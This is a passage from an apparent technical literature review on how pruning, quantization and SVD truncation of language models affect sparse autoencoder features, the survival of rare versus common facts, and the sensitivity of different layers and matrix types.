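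All four statistics are logarithms, and the logarithm of the ratio is exactly the logarithm of the peak minus that of the mean, so the data can't determine separate effects for the peak, mean and ratio. Adding rarity to the logarithm of the mean over all tokens gives the logarithm of the mean over only the tokens where the feature fires. A predictor that gives positive coefficients to both rarity and the mean over all tokens, as Duan's does, may therefore mostly measure how strongly a feature fires when it is active.

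Pruning and quantization damaged many of the same features. Duan removed about 16% of Gemma's weights by magnitude, which raised perplexity by roughly as much as rounding to six bits did. From the overlap he reports, nearly every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. In Pythia, about 94% did. The order of the features by damage was also almost the same under both methods, with a correlation of 0.98.

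Duan concludes that a feature's vulnerability depends more on its signal strength than on how compression changes the weights. If so, random errors added directly to the vectors should damage the same features, and we could learn little about the weights from the agreement between pruning and quantization. Comparing both methods with random errors of the same size would show how much of the pattern is specific to compression. Pruning may also have an effect of its own, because it damaged more of Gemma's features than quantization did at every firing rate, with the widest gap among the most frequent features. But the pruned model also had slightly worse perplexity, so some of the gap may come from heavier compression.

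### How well do existing SAEs fit pruned models?

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested whether an SAE trained on the original model still works on a compressed one. They used Wanda to remove half of the weights from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and found that the original SAEs performed about as well as SAEs newly trained on the pruned models. At one Gemma layer, replacing the attention output with the original SAE's reconstruction preserved the model's predictions slightly better than using the new SAE's reconstruction, with scores of 0.852 and 0.824 respectively.

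This shows that the old dictionary can still describe the pruned model's vectors reasonably well, but not that each feature still has the same meaning. Reconstruction error seems too insensitive to show that. In GPT-2, the researchers could set up to 90% of the SAE's own weights to zero with only a slight rise in error for the MLP output and the residual stream. If the error rises so little after such a large change to the dictionary, it could easily stay low when a few concepts are lost.

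It can also fail to reveal that the whole model is broken. Borobia and colleagues applied a published SAE to Gemma 3 after Wanda had removed half of its weights. The SAE left only 2.4% of the variance in the vectors unexplained, up from 1.1% before pruning, even though the model's perplexity had risen to 34,020. They conclude that existing SAEs remain usable on models pruned with Wanda. For a model this badly damaged, "usable" means only that the SAE can still reproduce the model's internal vectors.

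Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, looked beyond reconstruction by switching off selected SAE features. They removed half of the weights from four models with 70 million to 9 billion weights, and tested whether switching off the features for a concept made that concept harder to detect without affecting other concepts. They also tested whether switching off features removed a misleading link, such as one between gender and profession.

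| Gemma-2-2B, middle layers | Original | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved by the SAE | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 |
| Selective effect on one concept | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Removal of a misleading link | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 |

After magnitude pruning, the SAE preserved the model's predictions well, but the selective effect fell by 79% and the removal of misleading links by 57%. After pruning with Wanda, it preserved the predictions as well as in the original model, but the other two scores fell by 28% and 21%. An average over all features can therefore hide a serious loss of control over particular concepts, much as perplexity can. The scores cover groups of features, so they don't show whether rare or frequent features were damaged more.

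Gupte and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much worse the SAE's reconstruction can become. For a given SAE, the limit depends on the average squared change in a matrix's output. If ΔW is the change in the weights, e_i are the main directions of variation in the inputs, and λ_i is the average squared input along e_i, this quantity is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \lVert \Delta W e_i \rVert^2$$

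The same weight error does more damage along a heavily used direction. If the error in the output is 0.1 per unit of input, a direction with λ = 100 adds 1 to the total squared error, while a direction with λ = 1 adds only 0.01. This supports only a limited claim, that heavily used directions are at risk when a compression method ignores how much the model uses them. Magnitude pruning ignores this usage, Wanda partly accounts for it, and SparseGPT accounts for it more fully.

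Magnitude pruning did worst overall, as the formula suggests, but Wanda scored better than SparseGPT on most of the measures in both Gemma models. Gupte and colleagues also found that middle layers suffered most, even though the local change was smallest there. They suggest that errors accumulated from earlier layers, which a formula for one matrix can't capture.

The formula may help explain why switching from magnitude pruning to Wanda helped frequent features proportionally more in the matching study. In Gemma 3 at 30% pruning, the switch raised survival from 14.6% to 35.1% in the most frequent fifth of features and from 76.0% to 85.2% in the rarest fifth. Frequent features also gained proportionally more in Gemma 2 and Llama. These comparisons use the same doubtful matches, but the difference between the two methods may be more reliable than the survival rates because both used the same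 kind of SAE training.

### What this means for SVD truncation

No published study appears to have tracked SAE features through SVD truncation. For pruning and rounding, the evidence suggests that frequent features tend to be damaged modestly more, at least among features that fire on more than one token in a thousand. Shared starting weights may account for much of the far larger gap that Borobia and colleagues report.

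Truncation could well reverse the tendency. Truncation methods that first measure typical inputs keep the directions with the largest average squared output. A feature contributes its firing rate times the square of its strength, fh², to that average, so firing rate directly affects which directions are kept. Under the simple model of rounding, firing rate had almost no effect.

For example, suppose one feature fires on 10% of tokens with strength 1, and another fires on 0.1% with strength 5. Their directions are at right angles and the matrix passes both on equally.

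| | Frequent, weak feature | Rare, strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation after a random error of 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Contribution to average squared output | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| Result of random errors | Falls below the survival threshold | Survives |
| Result of whitened truncation that can keep only one | Survives | Removed |

Real features overlap, and many matrices write to the residual stream, so the reversal would rarely be this clean. Plain truncation ignores the inputs, so it won't necessarily preserve the frequent feature better than the rare one. Still, the example shows why a ranking of vulnerable features from pruning or quantization can't be assumed to hold for SVD. It also shows a weakness in using ε² to judge truncation. For a given rank, whitened truncation minimizes ε² for each matrix, but it can do so by removing a rare feature completely, because that feature adds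 so little to the total.

Duan's method would work for SVD with few changes. Researchers could truncate the matrices below a chosen layer, read that layer with the original SAE, and correlate each feature's activity before and after truncation. They would also need to test random errors of the same size, to separate the effects of truncation from general fragility. Measuring the rarest features would take much more text. In Duan's sample of 500,000 tokens, a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would fire only about five times, too few for a reliable correlation.

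## Are rare facts or common facts lost first?

Rare SAE features seem to survive pruning and quantization better than frequent ones, but researchers have long expected compression to harm unusual cases first. Much of this expectation comes from work on image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 classifiers at each of several pruning levels for *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). Removing 70% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, only from 76.7% to 75.0%, but 372 classes gained or lost significantly relative to the average. The images whose usual label changed under pruning were often hard rather than rare. In a sample that people inspected, 44% of these images required distinguishing similar things, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images.

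In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned language models with up to 33 billion weights and measured what share of the weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. They could remove 30% for trivia questions, 50% when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and 60% for learning a simple rule from examples in the prompt. Pruning therefore seemed to damage stored facts before the ability to use information in the prompt, but Jin and colleagues did not compare rare facts with common ones.

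### Seven kinds of damage, one order

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) tests whether the order of losses depends on the kind of damage. Evidence from semantic dementia suggests it might not. Patients with this disease lose unfamiliar knowledge before familiar knowledge, and small neural networks show the same pattern wherever researchers damage them.

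Wang and Bagci damaged eight models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, silencing random MLP neurons, and removing random layers. The other three were the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT and the quantization method GPTQ. They did not test SVD or any other low-rank method.

The models did 16 tasks, including adding numbers, naming capital cities, finding a code in the prompt and answering exam questions. Each task came in four formats. The model ranked a few candidate answers, wrote the bare answer, wrote it inside a JSON template (a structured data format), or wrote it twice with a comma in between.

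To compare tasks with different chance levels, Wang and Bagci measured how much of the model's ability above guessing remained:

$$c = \frac{a(d) - \kappa}{a(0) - \kappa}$$

a(0) is the accuracy of the intact model, a(d) is its accuracy at damage dose d, and κ is the accuracy of guessing. On a task with four options, κ is 25%, so a fall in accuracy from 85% to 55% gives c = 30/60, or 0.5.

They then fitted a model with one number for the damage and one for the task:

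$$c \approx e^{-n\,h(d)}$$

The strength h(d) is the same for every task, but the fragility exponent n depends on the task and its format. Suppose one task has an exponent of 1 and another has an exponent of 2. At a strength of 0.2, the first keeps 82% of its ability and the second keeps 67%. At 0.7, they keep 50% and 25%. More damage lowers both scores but never changes which task does worse.

Wang and Bagci fitted this formula separately for each model and kind of damage, and it explained between 70% and 95% of the variation. Two kinds of damage produce the same order of losses if their exponents rise and fall together. To test whether the exponents do, they split the logarithm of each one into a part for the task and a part for the format, then correlated the task parts.

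Within a model, the median correlation between two kinds of random damage was 0.90. The correlation between compression and random damage was almost as high, at 0.875. This is surprising because Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ use calibration text to determine what to change, so they could easily have spared different tasks than random damage did. A few extreme tasks account for part of the agreement. Without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, the correlation between compression and random damage fell to 0.73. That is still far above what shuffled task labels produced, which rarely exceeded 0.18.

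The order of loss was also similar across models, with a median correlation of about 0.92 between pairs of models pruned by the same method. Much of the order therefore seems to depend on what models learn and how people test them, rather than on which weights a method removes.

### Answer margin as a cause of fragility

The answer margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, explains much of the order in which tasks fail. Wang and Bagci measured the average margin for each task in intact models. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. The margin predicted this order better than the intact model's accuracy did in six of seven models, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain it. A model can be equally accurate on two tasks but have a much smaller margin on one of them.

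They also give a short derivation. Suppose that an answer has margin m and that damage shifts this margin by σξ, where σ is the typical size of the shift and ξ is random. The answer stays correct as long as m + σξ is above zero, so its chance of surviving depends only on the ratio m/σ. If the exponential formula also holds, the exponent must be a power of the task's typical margin μ:

$$n \propto \mu^{-\beta}$$

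If h grows with the variance of the shift, β equals 2, and doubling the margin divides the exponent by four. Damage that leaves 37% of one task would then leave 78% of a task with twice the margin. The median estimate of β across the eight models was 1.95, very close to 2, but individual models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07. Wang and Bagci also ran this test on data they had already seen.

The derivation assumes that damage shifts all margins by about the same typical amount. This is reasonable for random noise but much less so for SVD truncation, which can remove everything that distinguishes one pair of answers and leave another pair alone. In the earlier example of two African capitals, Nigeria's right answer led by 1.6 before truncation and Niger's by 0.2. Truncation to rank 1 lowered Nigeria's margin by 0.11 and Niger's by 0.94. Niger's small margin would have put it at risk from any damage,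 so a small margin should be a warning sign under SVD too. But margins alone may predict losses from SVD less well than losses from random damage.

### Which facts fail within a task

To compare rare and common facts, Wang and Bagci looked up how often each country and its capital appear together in Dolma, an open collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. They kept only the countries whose questions the intact model had answered correctly. For each country, they calculated survival, which is the average accuracy on that country across all the damaged versions of the model.

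Facts that appeared more often survived better in all eight models, with a median rank correlation of 0.42. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the frequency of the answer correlated with survival at 0.38. The effect held under every kind of damage, including pruning and quantization. For codes the model only had to find in the prompt, the correlation was 0.08, which suggests that frequency matters for recall rather than for writing an answer in general.

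The frequency of the capital mattered more than the frequency of the country. Among countries mentioned equally often, those with more frequently mentioned capitals survived better, with partial correlations from 0.48 to 0.70. The country's frequency made almost no difference when the capital's frequency was held constant.

The capital's own frequency even predicted survival better than the number of times it appeared with its country. This does not quite fit the associative memory model, in which a fact gets stronger each time its two parts occur together. Damaged models may be more likely to produce common names. When they got multiple-choice questions wrong, they picked the most common of the three wrong answers 48% to 62% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A common capital could then survive partly because the model produces it when it can't retrieve the fact. But when the models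 wrote their own answers, only 2% to 11% of the wrong ones named another capital from the test, so this bias probably explains only part of the effect.

When the model had to write the answer, the answer margin only weakly predicted which individual facts would survive compression, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.13. One likely reason is that Wang and Bagci measured the margin against three given alternatives, while a model writing freely can go wrong in many other ways. When the model instead chose among the options on SciQ, the correlations were 0.55 to 0.66. Rare facts may still fail first because their margins are small, but this measure of the margin does not capture most of the effect.

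The results for capitals also help explain why researchers disagree about whether fact recall is fragile. Recall of the capitals of well-known countries had some of the largest margins and survived longer than most other tasks. MMLU questions on subjects such as history and nutrition had middling margins and failed earlier than average. A study can therefore find that facts are lost early or late depending on which facts it tests.

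### How answer format changes the result

The format of an answer had an even larger effect than its frequency. Wang and Bagci compared the fragility exponents for each format with those for choosing among candidates:

| Format | Random damage | Compression | Random damage, ignoring template errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bare answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.45 |
| JSON template | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.64 |
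| Answer written twice | 8 | 6.5 | 1.93 |

These exponents imply that random damage that leaves 80% of a model's ability to choose an answer leaves about 72% of its ability to write the bare answer and only 17% of its ability to write the answer twice. Most of the extra loss comes from failures to follow the template. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors made when writing the answer twice broke the template. A strict test would count all of these as lost knowledge, although 79% of them still contained the right answer.

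Across all the damage tested, the share of ability kept differed by 42 percentage points between the most robust and most fragile formats, by 33 points between tasks with large and small margins, and by 17 points between the most common and rarest answers. Rarity therefore matters, but a change of format can easily hide its effect or create the appearance of one.

Correct guesses can similarly distort comparisons. Suppose that accuracy on yes-or-no questions falls from 80% to 65%, while accuracy on written answers falls from 60% to 40%. The written answers lose more points, but guessing alone would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions, so their accuracy above chance falls by half, from 30 points to 15, while accuracy on written answers falls by a third. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of fragile tasks, and in nine of them the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed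 after they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one format.

This criticism does not refute the result from Jin and colleagues. They required an exact match for trivia questions both with and without a supporting passage, and models still failed earlier on the questions without one. The passage gives the model a second source for the answer, which could easily widen the margin.

### How far the order predicts new losses

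If each task has a stable exponent, a compressed model's losses on a few tasks should predict its losses on the others. Wang and Bagci estimated the strength h from four calibration tasks, then predicted accuracy on the other twelve using exponents they had measured under random damage. Suppose h is 0.5, and two of the other tasks both start at 90% accuracy with a guessing rate of 25%. If their exponents are 0.5 and 2, the formula predicts 76% accuracy on the first and 49% on the second. Assuming that every task declines at the average rate would give 64% for both.

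The typical error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 for predictions that assumed a uniform decline. Exponents from other model families gave almost as accurate predictions. Errors of this size are acceptable for a rough forecast but too large to certify that a particular skill has survived. Two random runs of the same damage differed by a similar amount, so some of the error may be unavoidable noise.

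How well an individual fact survived random damage also partly predicted how well it survived compression. The correlation was about 0.7 for Wanda and SparseGPT and 0.58 for GPTQ, much higher than the correlations for answer frequency, which ranged from 0.23 to 0.37. Some facts are evidently fragile for reasons that their frequency does not capture.

Wang and Bagci preregistered most of their tests, which means that they wrote down their predictions and thresholds in advance. Several tests failed:

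- Under GPTQ, the order in one model did not predict the order in another. The median correlation was 0.095, although GPTQ agreed fairly well with random damage within each model.
- For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems step by step, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in the order, short of the required 75%.
- When they set the guessing rate to zero for all written answers, choosing among candidates was more robust than writing the bare answer in only five of eight models, not the required seven.
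- The typical error in predicted accuracy missed their target of 10 percentage points.

The GPTQ failure is hard to interpret. If each model's GPTQ order resembles its order under random damage, and the random-damage orders resemble one another across models, then the GPTQ orders should also agree at least moderately. Noise may partly explain the failure, because Wang and Bagci could compare only six pairs of models and tested only three or four GPTQ settings per model, compared with eight for each pruning method. The failure on long answers is a clearer limit, because many people use language models mainly to produce them.

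Another control gives reason to doubt that the order extends to SVD. Wang and Bagci removed several consecutive layers near the end of each model instead of random layers. Only three models gave enough data, but the order changed in all three. In two, the correlation with noise damage was about 0.54, compared with 0.86 to 0.87 among the random kinds of damage. In the third, Qwen2.5-7B, it was close to zero. Damage concentrated in one part of a model may therefore cause its own pattern of losses.

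SVD truncation might do the same because it concentrates its damage in particular directions. But compression methods usually truncate matrices throughout the model, which could spread the losses enough to restore the shared order. Researchers could settle this by giving the same questions to models truncated to several ranks and comparing the exponents.

### The opposite result for famous and obscure entities

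Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found that compressed models kept a larger share of their correct answers about obscure entities than about famous ones. Their tests covered 11 quantization and pruning methods and three models with 8 to 9 billion weights.

The method closest to low-rank compression was SliceGPT, which rotates a model's internal vectors onto their main directions of variation and deletes the weakest directions. At the mildest setting, it raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B from 9.6 to about 36,000 and did even worse on Gemma-2-9B. It raised Llama's perplexity only from 7.1 to 19, which suggests that the other two failures may have come from the setup. Wu and colleagues left SliceGPT out of the comparison because of these failures, so their findings about facts cover only pruning and quantization.

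Wu and colleagues' main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works. They sorted the questions by the Wikipedia page views of the entity asked about and split them into equal thirds. They counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer, then divided each third's accuracy after compression by its accuracy before.

Head facts stayed more accurate than tail facts in most settings where the model still worked, but they lost a larger share of their original accuracy in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. With ordinary 4-bit quantization, the shares differed little. When pruning removed half the weights in a fixed pattern, tail facts kept 23 to 40 percentage points more of their original accuracy than the model did overall, while head facts kept 4 to 14 points less. The effect was weaker on Head-to-Tail, a similar set of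 questions about films, books, research and general knowledge. There, tail facts kept a larger share than head facts in 82 of 105 combinations.

Wu and colleagues also found that the models remained fairly confident in many of their new errors. After 4-bit GPTQ, Llama wrongly answered 22% of the PopQA questions it had previously answered correctly. Its median confidence in those wrong answers was 0.60 for head facts and 0.50 for tail facts. Wu and colleagues had first adjusted the confidence scores to match the share of correct answers on a separate set of questions.

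Given these figures, a user can't rely on low confidence to reveal a lost fact. Confidence dropped close to zero only in some of the most damaged models, such as Llama after 2-bit GPTQ, which had lost 97% of its previously correct PopQA answers. The figures don't prove that compression made the models overconfident, since even a well-calibrated model should be wrong on 40% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.60.

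### Can guessing explain the conflict?

Wang and Bagci offer two explanations for the opposite result. One is that the frequency of the answer matters, rather than the fame of the entity in the question. For example, the answer to a question about an obscure athlete's sport may be "football", while the answer to a question about a famous novel may be an author who rarely appears elsewhere. The tail third of PopQA could then contain many common answers.

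This is plausible, but Wang and Bagci based it on 78 countries and their capitals. Sorting the PopQA questions by answer frequency would test it directly, but they did not do this.

Their other objection is that Wu and colleagues did not limit the comparison to facts that the intact model knew. An obscure fact can count as correct because the model gave a common answer and happened to be right. A compressed model may still give that common answer, so the lucky guess survives even though the model never knew the fact. Invented numbers show how this can reverse the comparison:

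| | Head facts | Tail facts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before compression | 50% | 15% |
| Accuracy after compression | 35% | 12% |
| Share kept | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy above guessing, before | 42 points | 7 points |
| Accuracy above guessing, after | 27 points | 4 points |
| Share kept above guessing | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The correction assumes that the model guesses right 8% of the time when it does not know the answer. Rare facts seem safer than common facts before this correction, but have lost more after it. The correction affects rare facts much more because correct guesses make up about half of their original score, but only a small part of the score for common facts.

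The starting scores in the example are close to real ones. Before compression, Llama answered 26% of the PopQA questions correctly and scored about 30 points higher on head facts than on the rest. That implies roughly 46% for the head third and 16% for each of the other two. The guessing rate is less certain because neither paper measured it. In the example, the order reverses only if guesses are right more than 6.25% of the time. The larger gaps after heavy pruning would require a higher rate.

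In their appendix, Wu and colleagues compared only questions that the intact model had answered correctly. Losses were greater for head facts than for tail facts in 93 of 105 combinations on PopQA, but in only 48 of 105 on Head-to-Tail. This weakens Wang and Bagci's second objection for PopQA, but the Head-to-Tail results don't clearly support either side.

Even this restriction does not remove lucky guesses, because a correct guess looks the same as a recalled fact. In the invented example, if the guesses stay correct after compression, the head loses 15 of its 50 correct points, or 30%, and the tail loses 3 of 15, or 20%. The tail still seems to lose less, although compression has removed a larger share of the facts the model had stored about obscure entities.

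Wu and colleagues could estimate the guessing rate from answers they already have. They could score each response against the correct answers to other questions of the same kind, such as the sports of other athletes. A response that often matches other people's correct answers is probably a default answer. They could then sort the same questions by answer frequency to see whether rare answers fail first after correcting for guessing.

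For now, the evidence that rare answers are lost first is somewhat stronger than the evidence that facts about famous entities are. Wang and Bagci found that rare answers tended to be lost first in two sets of questions, in every model and under every kind of damage they tested. The effect is modest, though, and the capitals in their questions belong to well-known countries, so it may not hold for the obscure facts in PopQA.

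### Rare words in small quantized models

Definitions of rare words are another useful test, because a model is unlikely to get one right by giving a common default answer. Singh and colleagues tested 27 quantized models, with 0.35 to 14 billion weights, on words including "dirge". All the models were in GGUF, a file format that many people use to run models on their own computers. The table gives the results for five of them at about 2.6 bits per weight.

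| Model | Included the word in a sentence, before and after | Defined it correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 91%, 89% | 84%, 48% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 97%, 93% | 72%, 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78%, 53% | 87%, 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96%, 92% | 89%, 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95%, 91% | 90%, 87% |

The gap between the two tests is, on its own, weak evidence about the effect of rarity. The prompt supplied the word, so a model could include it by copying, but to define the word it had to recall the meaning. Copying is probably easier for common words too.

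To separate rarity from difficulty, Singh and colleagues also asked for definitions of 100 common words. All eight models with fewer than two billion weights lost a larger share of rare-word definitions than of common-word definitions, and the difference was statistically significant in six. At about three bits per weight, the smallest model, Granite-4.0-H-350M, lost 47% of its rare-word definitions but only 3% of its common-word ones. Within the rare set, losses also increased with rarity in six of the seven small models that had a version at 2.6 bits.

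An automatic scorer checked the definitions for accepted synonyms, and it made more mistakes on damaged models. In the small models at 2.6 bits, a separate language model rejected about 21% of the definitions that the scorer had marked correct. When Singh and colleagues used this language model's judgments instead, each loss changed by at most 8 percentage points, so scoring errors can't explain the main result.

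Most models with at least three billion weights kept nearly all their definitions, although three builds stopped working altogether and Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, lost 43%. Singh and colleagues suggest that model size helps to reconcile their findings with those of Wu and colleagues, who tested larger models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues also compressed their models until they lost many facts. The better explanation is that Singh and colleagues measured how often words appear in text, while Wu and colleagues measured how famous entities are. A model has few chances to learn the meaning of a rare word, but a question about an obscure person can have a very common answer.

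### Why rare features can survive when rare facts do not

Compression can destroy rare facts even while rare SAE features survive, because a fact that seldom appeared in training does not have to depend on features that fire on few tokens. To name the capital of Niger, for example, a model may use common features for countries, capitals and Africa, along with a weaker one that distinguishes Niger from Nigeria. Compression could destroy the answer by disturbing any of them.

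The tests also differ in what they count as survival. A feature can stay above Duan's correlation threshold yet change enough to reverse a close answer. Suppose a feature normally has a strength of 10, and each unit adds 0.8 to the right answer's score relative to its closest rival. If the rest of the model puts the rival ahead by 7.5, the right answer leads by 0.5. If compression then weakens the feature by 10%, to 9, the right answer falls behind by 0.3 and the model gives the wrong answer.

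A common fact can survive even when compression damages a feature related to it. Compression may change a frequent feature enough for it to fail the correlation test, while the model still scores the right answer well above the alternatives. We therefore can't infer from a damaged feature that a fact was lost unless we know how much the answer depended on that feature.

The evidence on rare features is also weakest for the features most relevant to rare facts, because Duan left out the rarest features and shared starting weights may have inflated the survival rates that Borobia and colleagues report. To connect the evidence on features with the evidence on facts, researchers would need to compress one model, find the factual questions it can no longer answer, and check whether the features active on those questions changed more than the features active on questions about equally rare facts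 that it kept.

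## Where in a transformer does truncation do the most harm?

Where compression acts in the model may also affect which concepts it damages most. Removing the same share of directions from two matrices can have very different effects, so a concept that relies on a sensitive matrix could be at greater risk.

### Compressing one matrix at a time

Researchers measure a matrix's sensitivity by compressing only that matrix and recording how much perplexity rises. Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues (2026) did this in *SigmaScale*, using truncated SVD on two models of about eight billion weights each. They cut each attention and MLP matrix to nine sizes, from 90% down to 10% of its original parameter count, and used the results to choose a rank for each matrix. Because the test makes one cut at a time, it doesn't measure how errors from many cuts combine.

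Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, mapped in detail how compression affects different parts of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 with 117 million weights. They compressed single layers, single types of matrix across all layers, and single types within one layer. Their method involved more than SVD. It seems to have kept only the largest 5% of the weights and then truncated the result to rank 16 or 32. Rank 16 is about 2% of the 768 directions in each MLP matrix, so the cuts there were far deeper than in practical compression.

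| Compressed part of GPT-2 Small | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| First layer | 1,539,140 |
| Any one of layers 7 to 11 | 26 to 29 |
| Last layer | 60 |
| Expanding MLP matrix of the first layer only | 459,927 |

Compressing the expanding MLP matrix in any one of the first three layers raised perplexity by more than 1,000, while compressing it in any later layer raised perplexity by less than 4. The increase fell about 250-fold between the third and fourth layers (numbered 2 and 3).

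This is partly because the first layer makes the residual stream vector about 11 times as long, so its output accounts for most of what the stream then contains. If compression corrupts that output, every later layer starts from a badly wrong vector. Basu and colleagues also found that the first layer's MLP operated at close to full rank, which leaves few directions to discard safely.

They offer a further explanation based on how errors travel through the model. If h_t is the residual stream at layer t and e_t is the error in it, the ratio

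$$\rho_t = \frac{\lVert e_{t+1}\rVert^2 / \lVert h_{t+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t\rVert^2 / \lVert h_t\rVert^2}$$

is below 1 when the error shrinks relative to the stream and above 1 when it grows. Basu and colleagues argue that early compression hurts most because its errors pass through more of these steps. But in GPT-2 Small every ratio was below 1, so an early error should shrink more than a late one before it reaches the output. The large initial error in the first layer is therefore a better explanation for this model. Their argument could still apply to models such as Qwen3-8B, where the error grew at 17 of the 35 steps.

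The early-layer collapse also appeared in GPT-2 Medium, where compressing the expanding MLP matrix of the first layer raised perplexity from about 20 to 315,029. It did not appear in Mistral-7B, where pruning 90% of the weights in any single layer raised perplexity by at most 33. Basu and colleagues pruned only the first layer of six models. The share of weights they could remove before perplexity rose by 100 ranged from 50% in the two GPT-2 models to 95% in Mistral-7B. Wider models generally tolerated more pruning, but Qwen3-8B reached only 80% although it is as wide as Mistral-7B.

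Low-rank methods also do the most damage near the start of Llama 2 7B. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) tested its 32 layers one at a time, using matrix factorization and related methods for arrays with more than two dimensions. The earliest layers were the most fragile and the middle layers the least, though compressing the MLP became more harmful again towards the end. Near the layer that contains the model's "super-weight", a single weight with an outsized effect on its output, low-rank compression did much more harm than pruning, evidently because a few strong directions could not replace the full matrix there.

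### Attention or MLP?

The ranking of matrix types is less stable than the ranking of layers. In GPT-2 Small, the expanding MLP matrix was by far the most sensitive type, followed by the query and key matrices, the shrinking MLP matrix, the attention output matrix and the value matrix. Compressing the expanding MLP matrix in all 12 layers raised perplexity by 34,396, about 46 times the increase of 741 from compressing the value matrix. MLP matrices were not consistently more sensitive than attention matrices, since the shrinking MLP matrix ranked below the query and key matrices.

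When Basu and colleagues repeated the test with Wanda, which takes account of the inputs, the differences between matrix types shrank to between threefold and sevenfold in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3.5-2B. MLP matrices remained more sensitive overall in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3.5-2B and Mistral-7B, but the ranking of individual matrix types changed. The query matrix of GPT-2 Small went from second most sensitive to least. The value matrix, the least sensitive in GPT-2 under the cruder method, was the second most sensitive in Llama 2. Much of the original pattern of sensitivity therefore came from the compression method.

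Low-rank studies mostly find that at least some attention matrices are easier to compress. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that compressing the query or key matrices of Llama 2 7B by 60% raised perplexity by no more than 2%. *LORD* (2023), a study of models that write code, found that cutting the rank of CodeGen's combined query, key and value matrix by about 40% raised perplexity by less than 1%. Cuts to the shrinking MLP matrix also did less harm than cuts to the expanding one in both models tested, as they did in GPT-2 Small.

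*SPQ* (2026) compared SVD with pruning directly. For the same memory, SVD did less harm to attention than to the MLP, while pruning whole units did less harm to the MLP. The parts of a model that best tolerate pruning may therefore not be the parts that best tolerate truncation.

How cuts are spread across layers can matter more than which type of matrix is cut. *Characterizing the Accuracy -- Efficiency Trade-off of Low-rank Decomposition in Language Models* (2024) found that, for the same total saving, compressing one matrix in each of many layers did more harm than compressing every matrix in a few layers. This fits the idea that small errors accumulate when each layer works on the damaged output of the one before.

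### When token vectors become more alike

Perplexity measures how much truncation worsens a model's predictions, but not how it changes the vectors inside the model. Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, used plain SVD to truncate the attention matrices in every layer of GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M, which made the vectors for different tokens in a sentence more alike.

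The main measure was effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors really uses. If σ_i are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of them accounts for 70% of the total and the others for 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

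Truncating weight matrices to one eighth of their rank lowered the effective rank at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small from 4.21 to 3.55 and raised the average cosine similarity between token vectors from 0.607 to 0.687. In untrained transformers, the same truncation raised the effective rank, so the effect depends on the weights learned in training.

For vectors of equal length, this increase in similarity means a typical pair is about 11% closer. A uniform loss of this kind would make the model get fine distinctions wrong before coarse ones. Suppose the rest of the model favours the wrong answer by 1 point. A coarse distinction, such as a person's name against a place name, adds 3 points for the right answer, while a fine one, between two similar names, adds 1.1. If both contributions shrink by 11%, the coarse distinction still leaves the right answer ahead by 1.67 points, but the fine one leaves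 it behind by 0.02.

That calculation is only an illustration, because Kalvakolanu did not test any concepts or answers. The average similarity between a sentence's tokens also doesn't show which distinctions shrank, because two names could stay just as far apart while other pairs moved closer.

Truncation lowered the effective rank at layer 8 from 3.16 to 2.93. Because truncation also makes the attention matrices weaker overall, that weakening alone could explain the fall. To test this, Kalvakolanu scaled down the original value and output matrices, without truncating them, until their product could stretch a vector by the same maximum amount as the truncated version. Scaling lowered the effective rank only to 3.12, which is about 17% of the fall. Kalvakolanu attributes the other 83% to the choice of directions that truncation removed.

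The control shows that a smaller maximum stretch isn't the main cause, but it doesn't match the total change in the output. Scaling shrinks every direction by the same proportion, while this truncation deletes seven eighths of the directions in each matrix. The remaining 83% could come from losing particular directions or from a larger change overall. The comparison also used only one layer of one small model and a few sentences.

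### Controls of equal distortion

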